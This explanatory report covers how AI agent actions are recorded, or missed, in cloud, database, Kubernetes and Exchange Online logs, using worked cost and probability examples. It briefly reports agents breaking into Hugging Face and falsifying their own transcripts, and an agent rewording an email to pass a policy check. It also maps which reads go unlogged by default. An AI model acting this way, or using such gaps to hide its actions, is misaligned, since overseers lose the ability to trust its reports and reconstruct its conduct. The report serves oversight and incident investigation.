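# AI agent actions that leave no outside record, and what logging rules could change

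## How an agent's action leaves a record, and how it can leave none

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It opens files, runs commands, queries databases and sends requests to other companies' services, often for hours with nobody watching. A program called the harness assembles the text the model works from and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to use a program or service. Most harnesses store a transcript of the agent's inputs, tool calls and results in order, along with its reasoning if the operator keeps it. If a customer list leaks, or a table disappears from a database that an agent could reach, the transcript is the first place to look.

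Transcripts are sometimes missing or inaccurate, though. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. An investigator who cannot rely on the agent's own logs turns to the logs of the systems it accessed. Those may contain a precise entry for the action, an entry that fits several possible actors, or no entry at all. If there is no entry, the investigator has to decide how strongly its absence suggests that the agent did not act.

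An agent-side record comes from the agent's operator or from its harness, the software that runs the agent. The main example is the transcript. An environment-side record comes from a system the agent acted on, such as a storage service or a database. That system often belongs to a counterparty, meaning an outside person, company or service whose system the agent used or affected. But even when a company's agent works inside the company's own cloud account, the cloud provider's log is environment-side, because neither the agent nor its harness wrote it.

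### One task, step by step

Suppose a company asks its agent for a weekly sales summary in euros. The agent reads a spreadsheet from cloud storage, queries a database for the matching orders, runs a short script on its own machine to combine the two, and calls an outside service for the exchange rate.

Suppose the spreadsheet is stored in S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent reads it through a call named GetObject, which CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs activity in a customer's account, can record. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, an entry includes the time, the identity that made the request, the action, the network address it came from and the parameters sent with it. It can also include the client software and the resource. The time comes from the AWS host that handled the call, so a wrong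 clock on the agent's machine does not affect it. The response field is empty for read-only calls. An investigator could learn from this entry which account requested which file, when and from what address, but not what the file contained.

Whether the entry exists depends on whether the action counts as a management event or a data event. A management event is a log entry for creating, changing or configuring a resource, such as giving a user new permissions. A data event is a log entry for reading, writing or deleting the content held in a resource, such as a GetObject call. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* explains that trails, the standing logs a customer sets up, include only management events by default. Data events are often high in volume, and AWS's *Logging data events* adds that they cost extra. The company may therefore have a good record of who configured its storage but no record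 of who read the files in it.

The database query could leave a record in the database server's own log. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a log entry can include the time, user name, database, client address, application name and full text of the query. But by default, PostgreSQL has statement logging turned off, and its log lines begin with only a time stamp and a process number.

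Even full logging has limits. When Bauman (2025), in *Doc update proposal for the note on log_statement*, asked PostgreSQL's developers what the log guarantees, Bruce Momjian answered that the server writes the entry when it starts running a statement. The entry is evidence that someone submitted a query, not that the query succeeded. Bauman also asked what happens if the server cannot write to its log, for instance because the disk is full. As he read the code, the statement runs anyway, and another developer, David Johnston, agreed, since stopping the server over a missing log line would be too harsh. This is probably rare, but it means a query can run with logging on and leave no entry.

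No outside party takes part in the third step. The script runs on the agent's machine, so the harness is the natural place to record it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves everything that passes through a tool in a plaintext transcript on disk, including file contents and command output. This is far more than CloudTrail or PostgreSQL would keep, because it includes the results as well as the agent's requests. The operating system may also log which programs ran, but that log counts as agent-side too, because it is on the same machine and the same operator controls it.

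The request for the exchange rate arrives at a counterparty's server, which could log the time, the API key (the credential that identifies the customer), the sending address and the question. The company's own network equipment might record that a connection went out, but usually not its content, because encryption hides that. An investigator has to ask the counterparty for the rest, and the counterparty chose its logging settings for its own reasons. Records can be easier to match within a single cloud. If Bob uses an encryption key that belongs to Alice's AWS account, CloudTrail sends each of them a log entry, and both entries contain the same identifier so that they can be matched. Two unrelated companies on the open internet have no such arrangement unless they build one.

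### Why investigators want the outside record

An investigator could learn more from the transcript of the sales task than from all the other logs combined, if the transcript exists, is complete and is unaltered. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. A user can shorten that period, delete a project's transcripts with one command or turn transcripts off, and Anthropic warns that only file permissions protect the transcripts.

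A log can record an agent's actions and still omit details an auditor needs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. Its log contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from one worded to get around the rules. They also point out that people copy agents' output into reports and ticketing systems that strip out the details of how the agent produced it, and that when several vendors are involved, none may hold the whole trace.

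Nian and colleagues compared existing tools and frameworks for making agents accountable and found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection for their records. An environment-side record helps because another party's software writes it at the time of the action, and that party has no stake in how the agent's work looks. But an agent with administrator rights over a cloud account can access the account's log settings, although changing them is itself a management event.

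### Four gaps

The system may never have logged the action. If the company above left data events off, it has no entry for the action, and the investigator cannot recover one later.

A log can also exist but lack the entry, either because the action was never recorded or because the entry was later deleted. Sampling means recording only a fraction of events, chosen by chance or by a rate limit, so any one action may be missing. The retention period is how long the log's owner keeps it before deleting it. AWS (2025) gives 90 days for CloudTrail's searchable history of management events, which is long enough to look into a break-in noticed the same week but not one discovered after five months. Deletion is usually final. Anthropic, for example, tells its enterprise customers that data past its retention period "cannot be recovered".

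Some actions affect only the agent's machine. The script in the third step changed only files there, so there is no outside party to ask about it.

Finally, the counterparty may keep no logs, and may have promised not to. Zero data retention is a contract or setting under which a service does not store requests and responses after answering. This gap is harder to object to than the others because customers with confidential material ask for it. By contrast, services leave reads out of their default logs mostly because of cost and volume, and a log that has expired is missing because nobody asked for it soon enough.

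### Entries that do not identify the agent

An entry can survive all this and still not show who acted. The simplest case is an agent that works under a person's login. According to the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, users across industries give agents their passwords, API keys and session cookies, and the agent's actions are then indistinguishable from the user's "in every audit log". In the sales example, the CloudTrail entry would carry the name of the analyst who set up the agent. If she also opened the spreadsheet that morning, the log would have two entries under her name. The network address or client software might distinguish them, but probably not if she and the agent use the same laptop and tools.

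Shared credentials hide outsiders too. In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and used it for three weeks to run up usage worth about $600,000 (METR, 2026). The usage was recorded the whole time, but under METR's name, and METR was so used to heavy usage from its own experiments that the increase did not stand out at first.

Delegation can leave further gaps in the record. For example, one agent plans a task, and a second carries it out by calling a tool that calls a service. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, observes that the software that decides whether to allow a request reduces such a chain to one member, usually the most recent caller. A log that records only that caller omits the rest of the chain, including the person or agent that started the task.

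Some AWS features are partial remedies. AWS runs managed servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and these servers mark every AWS call that passes through them. AWS offers the marks so that access rules can separate AI-driven actions from human ones. For cases where a customer delegates access to an outside vendor, AWS's *CloudTrail* page describes a field that holds the vendor's account number alongside the customer's role. An agent that calls AWS directly with its user's key gets neither the mark nor the vendor field.

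### What an empty search is worth

Suppose the investigator searches the environment-side records for the agent's read of the spreadsheet and finds nothing. How far this should move her depends on coverage, the probability that an action, if it happened, can still be found in the records and tied to the agent. Coverage c is a product:

c = P(recorded) × P(still kept, given recorded) × P(tied to the agent, given kept)

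If the read happened, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − c. If it did not happen, the search always comes back empty, ignoring false matches, where someone else's read is mistaken for the agent's. By Bayes' rule, an empty search multiplies the odds that the read happened by the ratio of these probabilities, 1 − c.

If the odds that the read happened are even before the search, an empty search with c = 0.9 lowers them from 1:1 to 0.1:1, a probability of about 9%. With c = 0, the probability stays at 50%, however many hours the search took. If other evidence had already put the odds at 4:1 in favor of the read, an empty search with c = 0.9 would still leave a probability of about 29%.

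Coverage, c, is the product of three factors, so it can be mediocre even when each factor is fairly high. If each is 0.9, c is about 0.73, and an empty search lowers the probability that the agent took the action from 50% to about 21%. If any factor is zero, c is zero. The first factor is zero if data event logging was off, and the second is zero if the log has expired. The third can be close to zero if the agent shares a login with its user. In that case, the search will seldom come back empty, but will return a list of reads that either of them could have made.

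Coverage also has to be measured for a particular kind of action on a particular date, not for a log as a whole. PostgreSQL has a setting that logs statements that change data but omits plain reads. A company that uses it could have coverage near 1 for an agent deleting orders and 0 for the same agent copying them. An action also counts as recorded only if the entry has enough detail to answer the question being asked. If the question is which customers' data the agent saw, an entry without the text of the query does not count. Nian and colleagues prove that when a field that a rule depends on is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, no matter how many events the log contains.

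Investigators will rarely know c precisely, but they can often tell a high value from zero. One way is to perform a harmless read of the same kind and check for an entry, as long as the settings have not changed since the incident. A second log helps if it fails for different reasons. If two independent logs each have coverage of 0.5 and both are empty, a 50% probability that the action happened falls to 20%. The second log adds much less if both depend on the same shared login.

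This is the difference between "no evidence of access" and "evidence of no access". "No evidence of access" means only that a search found nothing, which is true of every search at c = 0. Concluding that no access occurred requires a reason to think that access would have shown up. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem in agents' own traces, where a missing step may never have occurred or may not have been recorded, and they leave it open.

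METR has published statements of both sorts. After an initial scan of its own tests, it wrote that it currently had "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties", without describing what the scan could have caught. It went further about an incident in May 2026, when attackers probed a query tool on its website. A bug in the tool could have given them access to unpublished data. METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug, and it gave reasons to believe they had not. They would have had to find and exploit the flaw, then identify and download the sensitive transcripts, all without setting off an error message, and they made no further attempt when the tool came back online. METR is making an argument about coverage, that a real intrusion would very likely have left errors behind. The argument seems fair, though METR gives no figure for how much of the query traffic its logs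 captured at the time. It has since increased its logging of database queries and API usage.

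## Reads of cloud storage and databases that are not logged by default

When an agent copies a file without changing it, an investigator has no altered contents or missing rows to work back from, so the investigation depends almost entirely on whether the storage system logged the read. Many widely used systems log reads only if the customer turned on read logging beforehand.

### What CloudTrail records about S3

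S3 stores files as objects in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, calls that act on a bucket, such as creating it or changing who may use it, are management events, which CloudTrail records by default. Calls that act on an object are data events, which it does not record by default. GetObject is a data event because it reads an object.

PutObject and DeleteObject, which write and delete files, are also data events, so by default CloudTrail does not log an agent's changes to files either. But a changed or missing file is evidence that something happened.

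AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* explains that when customers turn on data events, each CloudTrail entry includes, beyond the basic fields, the session's identity and whether the user logged in with a second factor. For GetObject, the entry may also include the number of bytes transferred. Entries usually arrive within five minutes.

An investigator who searches only the event history on the CloudTrail console will miss reads that were logged. The event history never contains data events, even in an account that pays for them, because CloudTrail puts them only in the log files that the customer has set up. A search there for GetObject therefore returns nothing, whether or not the agent read any objects.

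If an agent reads from a bucket in another company's account, CloudTrail can deliver the entry to both the account that made the request and the account that owns the bucket. Each company receives the entry only if it has configured logging, and neither controls the other's settings. A company investigating its own agent may therefore have the only record of a read, or the other company may have it.

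AWS also classes a good deal of agents' tool use as data events, including calls to the browser, code interpreter and memory of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. A company could run its agent entirely on AgentCore and have no CloudTrail record of those calls unless it had turned on data event logging.

### Server access logs

S3 offers a second log, the server access log, which the customer also has to turn on. It contains a line for each request to a bucket, with the object, the requester's address, the response code and the number of bytes sent. AWS delivers the log to another bucket for free and charges only for storage, so it is the cheaper way to record reads.

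AWS promises less for server access logs, which *Logging requests with server access logging* describes as delivered on a best-effort basis, typically within a few hours. AWS writes that lines are rarely lost but that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests", and it gives no loss rate. If one line in 100 were lost at random, an agent that read 40,000 objects would still leave about 39,600 lines. Those would make the bulk read obvious, but the company could not identify the other 400 or so objects from the log. If there was an even chance beforehand that the agent had read a particular file, finding no line for that file would lower the probability to about 1%, provided that any surviving line could be tied to the agent.

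Real losses may well be more uneven than that. When a customer turns access logging on, S3 may log some of the next hour's requests and miss others. An investigator who turns it on during an incident should not assume that the first hour of logs is complete.

The access log also gives less detail about who made a request. For a request from within the same account, it records the full name of the user or role, but AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* notes that the log omits session details, whether the requester used a second factor, and the chain of roles that led to the request. For a request from another account, it records only an account-level identifier.

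AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail for recording actions on objects. Customers can use digital signatures to check whether CloudTrail's log files have been altered, which they cannot do with S3's access logs. But only the access logs include requests with invalid credentials, so an investigator would need them to learn whether an agent tried expired or made-up keys before finding one that worked. Both logs are delivered on a best-effort basis, so neither is guaranteed to record every read.

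### An intruder who could reach every bucket

tecRacer's *CloudTrail Data Events* describes a break-in at an AWS account that the cloud consultancy helped investigate in 2021. The intruder had taken access keys from a vulnerable application. CloudTrail had recorded the intruder's searches for more passwords and keys, so the investigators could tell the customer which keys to replace and which outside services to check. They used a separate log, kept by the load balancer that passes web traffic to the application, to work out how the attack began. They also judged it highly unlikely that the intruder had gained wider permissions.

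The investigators established that the intruder had access to every S3 bucket in the account, but they could not check what the intruder had downloaded, because logging of data events was off. It could have been anything from no files to all of them. The intruder stopped suddenly and never came back, which is consistent with either finding nothing of interest or already having a full copy. tecRacer cited the EU's data protection law as a concern, since such accounts can contain customer data and invoices.

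This intruder was presumably a person, not an AI agent, but an agent with valid keys would have left the investigators in the same position. The account of the intrusion is five years old, but AWS still has the same default.

### Defaults in other systems

Google Cloud divides its logs along similar lines. It always logs administrative changes, and customers cannot disable this. Reads and writes of stored data go in the Data Access logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes these as off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data warehouse. Google's servers for the Model Context Protocol, which agents can use to reach its cloud, also write to the Data Access logs, so a customer has to turn them on to see what an agent did through those servers. Google writes no audit log for resources open to the public, in part to protect the identities of the people who use them.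 Even with the Data Access logs on, Google would not log an agent's read of a file that someone had made public by mistake.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, automatically collects an activity log and metrics. Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* explains that Azure does not collect resource logs until the customer creates a setting for each resource. In Azure's file storage, reads belong to the resource-log category StorageRead. For Azure SQL Database, Microsoft warns that turning on a setting labeled "audit" does not turn on the database's own auditing, which the customer has to enable separately.

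The ordinary way to read data from a database is a SELECT statement, and PostgreSQL does not log these by default. The log_statement setting, described in PostgreSQL's *Error Reporting and Logging*, controls this. Romanoff's *PostgreSQL parameter log_statement* lists four values for the setting, of which only "all" includes SELECT. MySQL has a general query log that would include SELECT, but it is off by default. MySQL's binary log, which administrators use to copy changes to other servers, contains only statements that change data. MySQL also has a slow query log, which someone may have turned on to look for performance problems. It might record an agent exporting a whole table, but not one looking up a single customer.

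Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines. Programs ask it for information with "get" and "list" requests, which can return passwords and keys as well as harmless status reports. Kubernetes' *Auditing* says that the system logs no requests unless the administrator supplies a file of rules. On Google's managed version, GKE, most changes go to a log that is always on, while get and list requests go to the Data Access log, according to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*. On Amazon's version, EKS, every log type is off by default, according to AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*.

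| System | Type of read | Default | What the customer has to turn on | Official documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | GetObject | Off | Data events on a trail, or server access logs | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Reads of stored data | Off, except BigQuery | Data Access logs for the service | Google Cloud |
| Azure Blob Storage | Reads of files | Off | A diagnostic setting that includes StorageRead | Microsoft |
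| PostgreSQL | SELECT | Off | log_statement set to "all" | PostgreSQL |
| MySQL | SELECT | Off | General query log | MySQL |
| Kubernetes, self-managed | get, list | Off | An audit policy file and a destination for the log | Kubernetes |
| Kubernetes on GKE | get, list | Off | Data Access logs | Google Cloud |
| Kubernetes on EKS | get, list | Off | The "audit" log type | AWS |

A log can lose entries even when it is turned on. When Kubernetes sends its log to another server, it holds entries in a buffer and drops them if they arrive too fast, which could happen if an agent sends thousands of requests a minute. Administrators can instead choose a stricter mode, in which a request fails if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival. PostgreSQL's developers thought this approach was too harsh for a database.

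A log can also be on and still record too little. *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API*, published by the Kubernetes vendor Kubo in November 2026, describes an AI agent that Kubo ran on its own cluster. There were signs that the agent had changed something, so the team checked the audit log to find out what. They report finding only that a service account, which is a login for programs, had called the system at a certain time. They attribute this to the log recording that each request was made but not its content, and to several agent tasks sharing the same login.

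The missing content is mainly a problem for changes, because an entry for a read already shows which item the agent asked for. Logging the content of reads would also put a copy of every password a program looked up into the log. GKE records only the metadata of requests for secrets. Shared logins are as much a problem for reads as for changes, and no logging level fixes them. Kubo sells services in this area and so has a reason to stress the problem, but its account is consistent with Kubernetes's own description of its logs.

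### An agent reads 40,000 files and changes nothing

Suppose an agent has a valid role, meaning a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. In ten minutes it reads 40,000 objects from an S3 bucket that normally receives 10 million reads a day. The objects average 2 MB, so it downloads 80 GB. It writes nothing, and the company has left both data event logging and server access logging off. A month later, somebody finds some of the files for sale.

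The best default record is the CloudTrail entry made when the agent assumed the role. CloudTrail logs this by default because it is a management event, and the entry shows who obtained the role's credentials, when and from what address. It proves that the agent could have read the files during that period, but not that it did. If the agent assumes the same role every morning for its normal work, the entry would exist whether or not it had copied anything, so it barely changes the odds that it did. The role's permissions are more useful because they limit what the agent could have read with that role, which may be the whole bucket or only one folder.

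Request metrics count the calls a storage service receives in each period. Azure collects storage metrics automatically, according to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference*, while S3 customers have to turn request metrics on. A burst of reads is easier to see in counts that cover shorter periods. The 40,000 reads are 0.4% of a normal day's traffic, too few to stand out in a daily total. But the bucket receives about 69,000 reads in an average ten minutes, and 40,000 more would be an increase of 58%. A count for each minute would probably show that something unusual happened, but not who was responsible or which files they read.

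Billing records also count requests, independently of the access log. AWS notes that its usage reports may include requests that never appeared in that log. These records are most useful for detecting unusual activity in buckets with little traffic. If an archive normally gets 50 reads a day, an extra 40,000 would be obvious on the bill even months later, but they would not stand out on the bill for the busy bucket in this example. A bill also cannot show which of the account's agents made the requests, unless only one of them had access.

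Network records can show how much data moved between two addresses. If the agent ran on a machine in the company's own cloud network and the company had turned on flow logs there, the logs might show 80 GB arriving from S3 within ten minutes. This would be strong evidence of a bulk download. It would not identify the files, but an investigator could check whether any folder in the bucket adds up to 80 GB. A low figure can be more informative, because a machine that received only 3 GB that day did not download all 40,000 files in full.

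That argument fails if someone used the agent's credentials from another machine. In tecRacer's case, the intruder worked from a commercial VPN address, so S3 would have sent any files straight there, not through the customer's network.

Encryption can leave a better trace of reads as a side effect. If the company encrypts the bucket with a key it manages through AWS's key service, S3 has to call that service to decrypt files, and CloudTrail records those calls as management events. Some configurations produce an entry for each object, but others reuse a key for many objects to save money, and their entries identify only the bucket. S3's default encryption uses keys managed by S3 and leaves no such entries in the customer's log.

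Together, these traces might show that the agent held the role at 9:00, that reads of the bucket jumped for the next ten minutes and that the agent's machine received 80 GB from S3. Most investigators would conclude that the agent had copied many files. They still could not list those files, and the company would need that list to know which customers to warn. The totals are more useful for ruling out access. If a complete count shows no reads of the bucket during the period, the agent did not read it, even if others shared its login.

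### Volume and cost

Vendors mostly say they leave these logs off because of their volume or cost. Google writes that Data Access logs can become very large. *CloudWatch logging*, a documentation page for the EKS cluster setup tool eksctl, says EKS logging is off by default because of the cost of ingesting and storing the data. tecRacer, which had just seen the harm this default can do, agreed that logging every read would enormously increase log volume and bring little benefit in most cases.

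The cost is easy to work out for S3. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events that CloudTrail delivers to a bucket. For 10 million reads a day:

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $10 a day

That is $300 for a 30-day month, or $3,650 a year. AWS has no free allowance for data events. It provides the first copy of a customer's management events for free, but charges $2.00 per 100,000 for further copies, 20 times the rate for data events. Under the default settings, the charge for recording an action therefore depends more on AWS's pricing than on the cost of producing an entry.

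Storage adds little to the bill. AWS does not give an average size for a log entry, but if each takes 1,500 bytes, a month of reads comes to about 420 GB. CloudTrail compresses its files, which AWS estimates are typically five to ten times larger when unzipped, so the company would store 42 to 84 GB. At $0.023 per GB a month, AWS's rate for long-term retention in CloudTrail Lake, storing one month of logs costs $1 to $2 a month. If the company kept every entry for a year, the monthly storage bill would level off at roughly $12 to $23. Searching the logs costs extra. Sending them to CloudWatch, AWS's service for searching and monitoring logs, instead of to a bucket would cost about $315 a month at the rates in AWS's example.

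For a company with 10 million reads a day, the $300 monthly charge is probably small compared with the cost of one investigation that ends without an answer. Recording the 40,000 reads in the example would have cost four cents. But the charge rises with the number of reads, and some data systems read the same files repeatedly. A company with 10 billion reads a day would pay $300,000 a month for a log consisting almost entirely of reads by its own routine jobs.

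Customers can reduce this cost by logging only some buckets, or by leaving out frequent calls that reveal little. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for any bucket that contains sensitive or business-critical files. If those buckets receive 5% of the company's reads, the bill falls from $300 to $15 a month. tecRacer recommends logging data events in production and security-sensitive accounts, and keeping the logs for longer than the company expects to take to discover an attack. It would leave data events off in test accounts because these should not contain real user data. But an agent with access to both kinds of account could copy customer files into a test bucket to try out a script. The log would show the agent reading the originals, but not who later read the copies.

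## Mailbox reads: the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion and the log that cost extra

Any S3 customer can pay to log reads, but until 2024, customers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, could log reads of individual messages only if they bought a more expensive license for each user. In 2023, intruders read mail at organizations on both kinds of license, and only those with the more expensive one could have logs showing which messages were read.

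The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Several sources link the group to China's government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

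Storm-0558 had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so Exchange Online treated the intruders as the mailboxes' owners. An AI agent working under its user's login is similarly hard for a mail system to distinguish from the user.

### How the State Department noticed

On June 16, 2023, analysts at the State Department saw several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule searched a log of MailItemsAccessed events, which Exchange Online creates when a person or program accesses messages in a mailbox. Each entry identifies the application involved. State had established which applications normally accessed its mailboxes, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern.

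The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The State Department rated the event as moderate but called Microsoft the same day. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the two agencies knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the intrusion.

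State had these entries because it had bought Microsoft's G5 license, which included Purview Audit (Premium). Few if any of the other victims had it. The license alone was not enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed this log in detail because it was so large, and State's rules drew on three years of experience with odd mailbox access. Even then, the log did not lead State to every affected account. State found one only by examining a server that the intruders had rented.

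### What the other victims could not check

The Commerce Department did not have the premium license. Microsoft told the department about the intrusion on June 23 and at first dated the access to June 21, but audit logs it provided later showed access as early as June 6. Microsoft turned on premium logging for Commerce but could not supply entries from before that point because it had never collected them.

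Microsoft had other logs, which its security teams used to follow the intruders. Commerce asked for these and received parts of its audit logs and a list of network addresses to search for. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that gaps in this material kept Commerce from fully assessing the intrusion. British victims lacked the premium logs too, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. These victims could establish that intruders had been in their mailboxes, but they had to rely on Microsoft, whose systems had failed, for much of the detail.

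Customers who lacked MailItemsAccessed entries would probably have had them if they had paid for the premium license. CISA downloaded mail by the intruders' method, using its own tokens, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating these entries. This kind of read was therefore almost certain to leave a record with the premium license, and left none without it. A federal memorandum already required agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for 30 months, but retention rules cannot help when the entries are never created.

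### What an entry contains

Microsoft announced the event in early 2019 and promised "comprehensive forensic coverage of mailbox accesses". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Promises Forensic Coverage of Mailbox Accesses* (2019) reported that Microsoft withdrew the feature that March. Microsoft later brought it back. As of April 2026, its documentation gave the goal as "forensics defensibility", meaning that a customer could argue that a particular message had not been compromised. A log meant to show that a message was not accessed needs high coverage.

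What the log shows depends on how the mail was accessed. Microsoft distinguishes two types of access. One is a bind, which is access to a single message, for instance in a web browser or through a program. Exchange Online records the message's identifier and groups all the binds in a two-minute interval into one entry, with a count. *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), from the security firm NVISO, gives an example in which one entry lists four messages from an inbox, with the size of each. An investigator can use the identifiers to find the messages and read them.

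When the desktop version of Outlook copies mail to a computer, which is called a sync, Exchange Online records only the folder. Microsoft says syncs move so many messages that logging each one would produce a huge volume of entries. It advises investigators to assume that everything in a synced folder is compromised.

To reduce what it calls noise, Microsoft also leaves repeat accesses out of the log. If the same message is opened twice within an hour, Microsoft doesn't log the second access unless something about it differs, such as the network address, client software, user or session. This does little harm when investigators need to know which messages an intruder saw, but it matters more when an agent shares its user's session. If an analyst opens a message at 9:00 and her agent opens it at 9:20 in the same browser session, the log may contain only her access.

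An entry also proves only that someone or something fetched a message, not that anyone read it.

### An agent reads 6,000 messages in an hour

Suppose an agent with valid access opens 6,000 different messages in one mailbox in an hour, through a programming interface that fetches them individually. These are binds, so Exchange Online groups them by two-minute interval:

60 minutes ÷ 2 = 30 entries, each listing about 200 messages

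An investigator could recover the identifiers of all 6,000 messages from these 30 entries, whereas the company in the S3 example could not list the files.

For years, though, Exchange Online temporarily stopped logging these events when there were too many. In June 2024, Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* stated that if the service created more than 1,000 entries in less than 24 hours, it stopped creating them for the next 24 hours. Microsoft's training page *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)* described the limit as applying to each mailbox separately.

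The agent's 30 entries are far below the limit of 1,000. A single session that produced one entry every two minutes would reach only 720 in a full day. Microsoft does not give a maximum number of messages per entry, so the actual number of entries could be higher, but it would pass the limit within the hour only if entries averaged fewer than six messages each.

A team of agents could exceed the limit more easily. Each entry holds only one session identifier, so agents with separate sessions presumably create separate entries. Twenty agents working through one shared mailbox would then create 600 entries an hour and reach the limit after 100 minutes. For the next day, the log would omit all reads of the mailbox, including any intruder's.

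Some practitioners describe a stricter limit. *Excessive Microsoft 365 Mailbox Items Accessed*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, gives the limit as 1,000 items rather than 1,000 entries. If that were right, the single agent would reach the limit after ten minutes, and about 5,000 of its 6,000 reads would be missing. If there was an even chance beforehand that the agent had opened a particular message, finding no entry for it would lower the probability only to about 45%, because the log would cover just one in six reads. Microsoft's own wording refers to audit records, so the looser limit is more likely.

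It is unclear whether either limit still applies. The April and May 2026 versions of Microsoft's page no longer include the section on the limit, so Microsoft may have removed the limit or only stopped documenting it. As recently as October 2025, NVISO told investigators to check for a pause before anything else, and to assume that the whole mailbox was compromised if they found one. This check is still worth making and takes little effort, because entries are marked to show when the limit was reached.

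The log is much less informative if the agent works through desktop Outlook. If the 6,000 messages are spread over four folders, the sync could leave as few as four entries, which would look the same whether Outlook had copied 6,000 messages or 60. In NVISO's example, an intruder had synced the inbox, sent mail, deleted mail and junk folders, and the investigators had to treat all four as compromised. They could separate the intruder's syncs from the owner's partly because the two used different versions of Outlook. An agent using the owner's copy of Outlook would not leave that clue.

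Once the mail is on the computer, Exchange Online cannot record who opens it. An agent on an analyst's laptop could read thousands of messages from the local copy without contacting Microsoft. The log would contain the same sync entries from the analyst's ordinary use of Outlook whether or not the agent had read anything.

Uncertainty about which messages an intruder read can be expensive. Microsoft gives the example of US health organizations, which have to report a breach of patient information unless they can prove that none was exposed. A hospital with a list of message identifiers could notify just the patients named in those messages, but if it had only the name of a folder, it might have to notify everyone whose information was in that folder.

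### How the default changed

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023. Eight days later, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it announced that customers with standard Purview Audit would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It would also double the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. CISA's director said that her agency had been working with Microsoft on the change for over a year, so the intrusion probably sped it up rather than prompted it.

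In the announcement, Microsoft did not directly explain why it had charged for these logs. It said that logs help in investigating attacks but do not prevent them, and that customers differ in where they store logs, how they analyze them and how long they keep them. Those differences are a reason to sell longer storage as an option, but they do not explain why Microsoft created no entry at all for customers on the standard license, which left them nothing to store or analyze.

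The list Microsoft published in October 2023 included sending mail, searching in Exchange and SharePoint, reading messages in Teams, and watching videos or opening transcripts in Stream. Records of searches may be nearly as useful as records of reads to someone investigating an agent, because they can show what the agent was looking for.

Microsoft had said the changes would begin in September 2023, but the mailbox log took much longer to arrive. That month, Office 365 for IT Pros (2023) tried to turn on MailItemsAccessed for a mailbox with an E3 license, the tier below E5, and Exchange Online blocked the change. In February 2024, *MailItemsAccessed Woes* (Hudak, 2024) still described the event as available only with the premium product. A Microsoft notice from January 2024 scheduled the general release to finish in mid-September 2024, 14 months after the announcement.

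Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* called the wait "simply unacceptable". Exchange Online checked the user's license before creating the entries, and the article argued that Microsoft's developers could easily have changed the check to accept a second license type. It acknowledged that the extra entries would need more storage.

The longer retention period came sooner, but only for new entries. Standard logs from before October 17, 2023 kept their 90-day limit.

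### What still costs extra in 2026

MailItemsAccessed is now on by default for users with E3 or E5 licenses. The remaining differences are mostly in how long customers can keep the entries and how fast they can export them, according to Microsoft's comparison of the two products:

| Feature | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox reads | Yes | Yes, with the message's sensitivity label |
| Default retention of mailbox entries | 180 days | One year |
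| Longest retention in Microsoft's log | 180 days | 10 years, with a further license for each user |
| Retention rules set by the customer | No | Yes |
| Export capacity | Baseline | About twice the baseline |

Microsoft's page on mailbox auditing still gives a retention period of 90 days, which could mislead investigators. That figure applies to entries stored in the mailbox itself, and Microsoft stopped writing new entries there in March 2025, according to its *Retirement of Search-MailboxAuditLog and New-MailboxAuditLogSearch Cmdlets by End of 2025* (2025).

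Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, lists a package that includes the premium product at $12 per user per month on top of E3. That is $144,000 a year for 1,000 users, or $7,200 if a company buys it only for the 50 people whose mail an agent can open. Customers on the standard license can also export their entries and keep them indefinitely in their own storage. Either way, they have to decide before the incident, because upgrading afterward does not change how long existing entries are kept and could not recover the ones Commerce was missing.

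### How much the new default recovers

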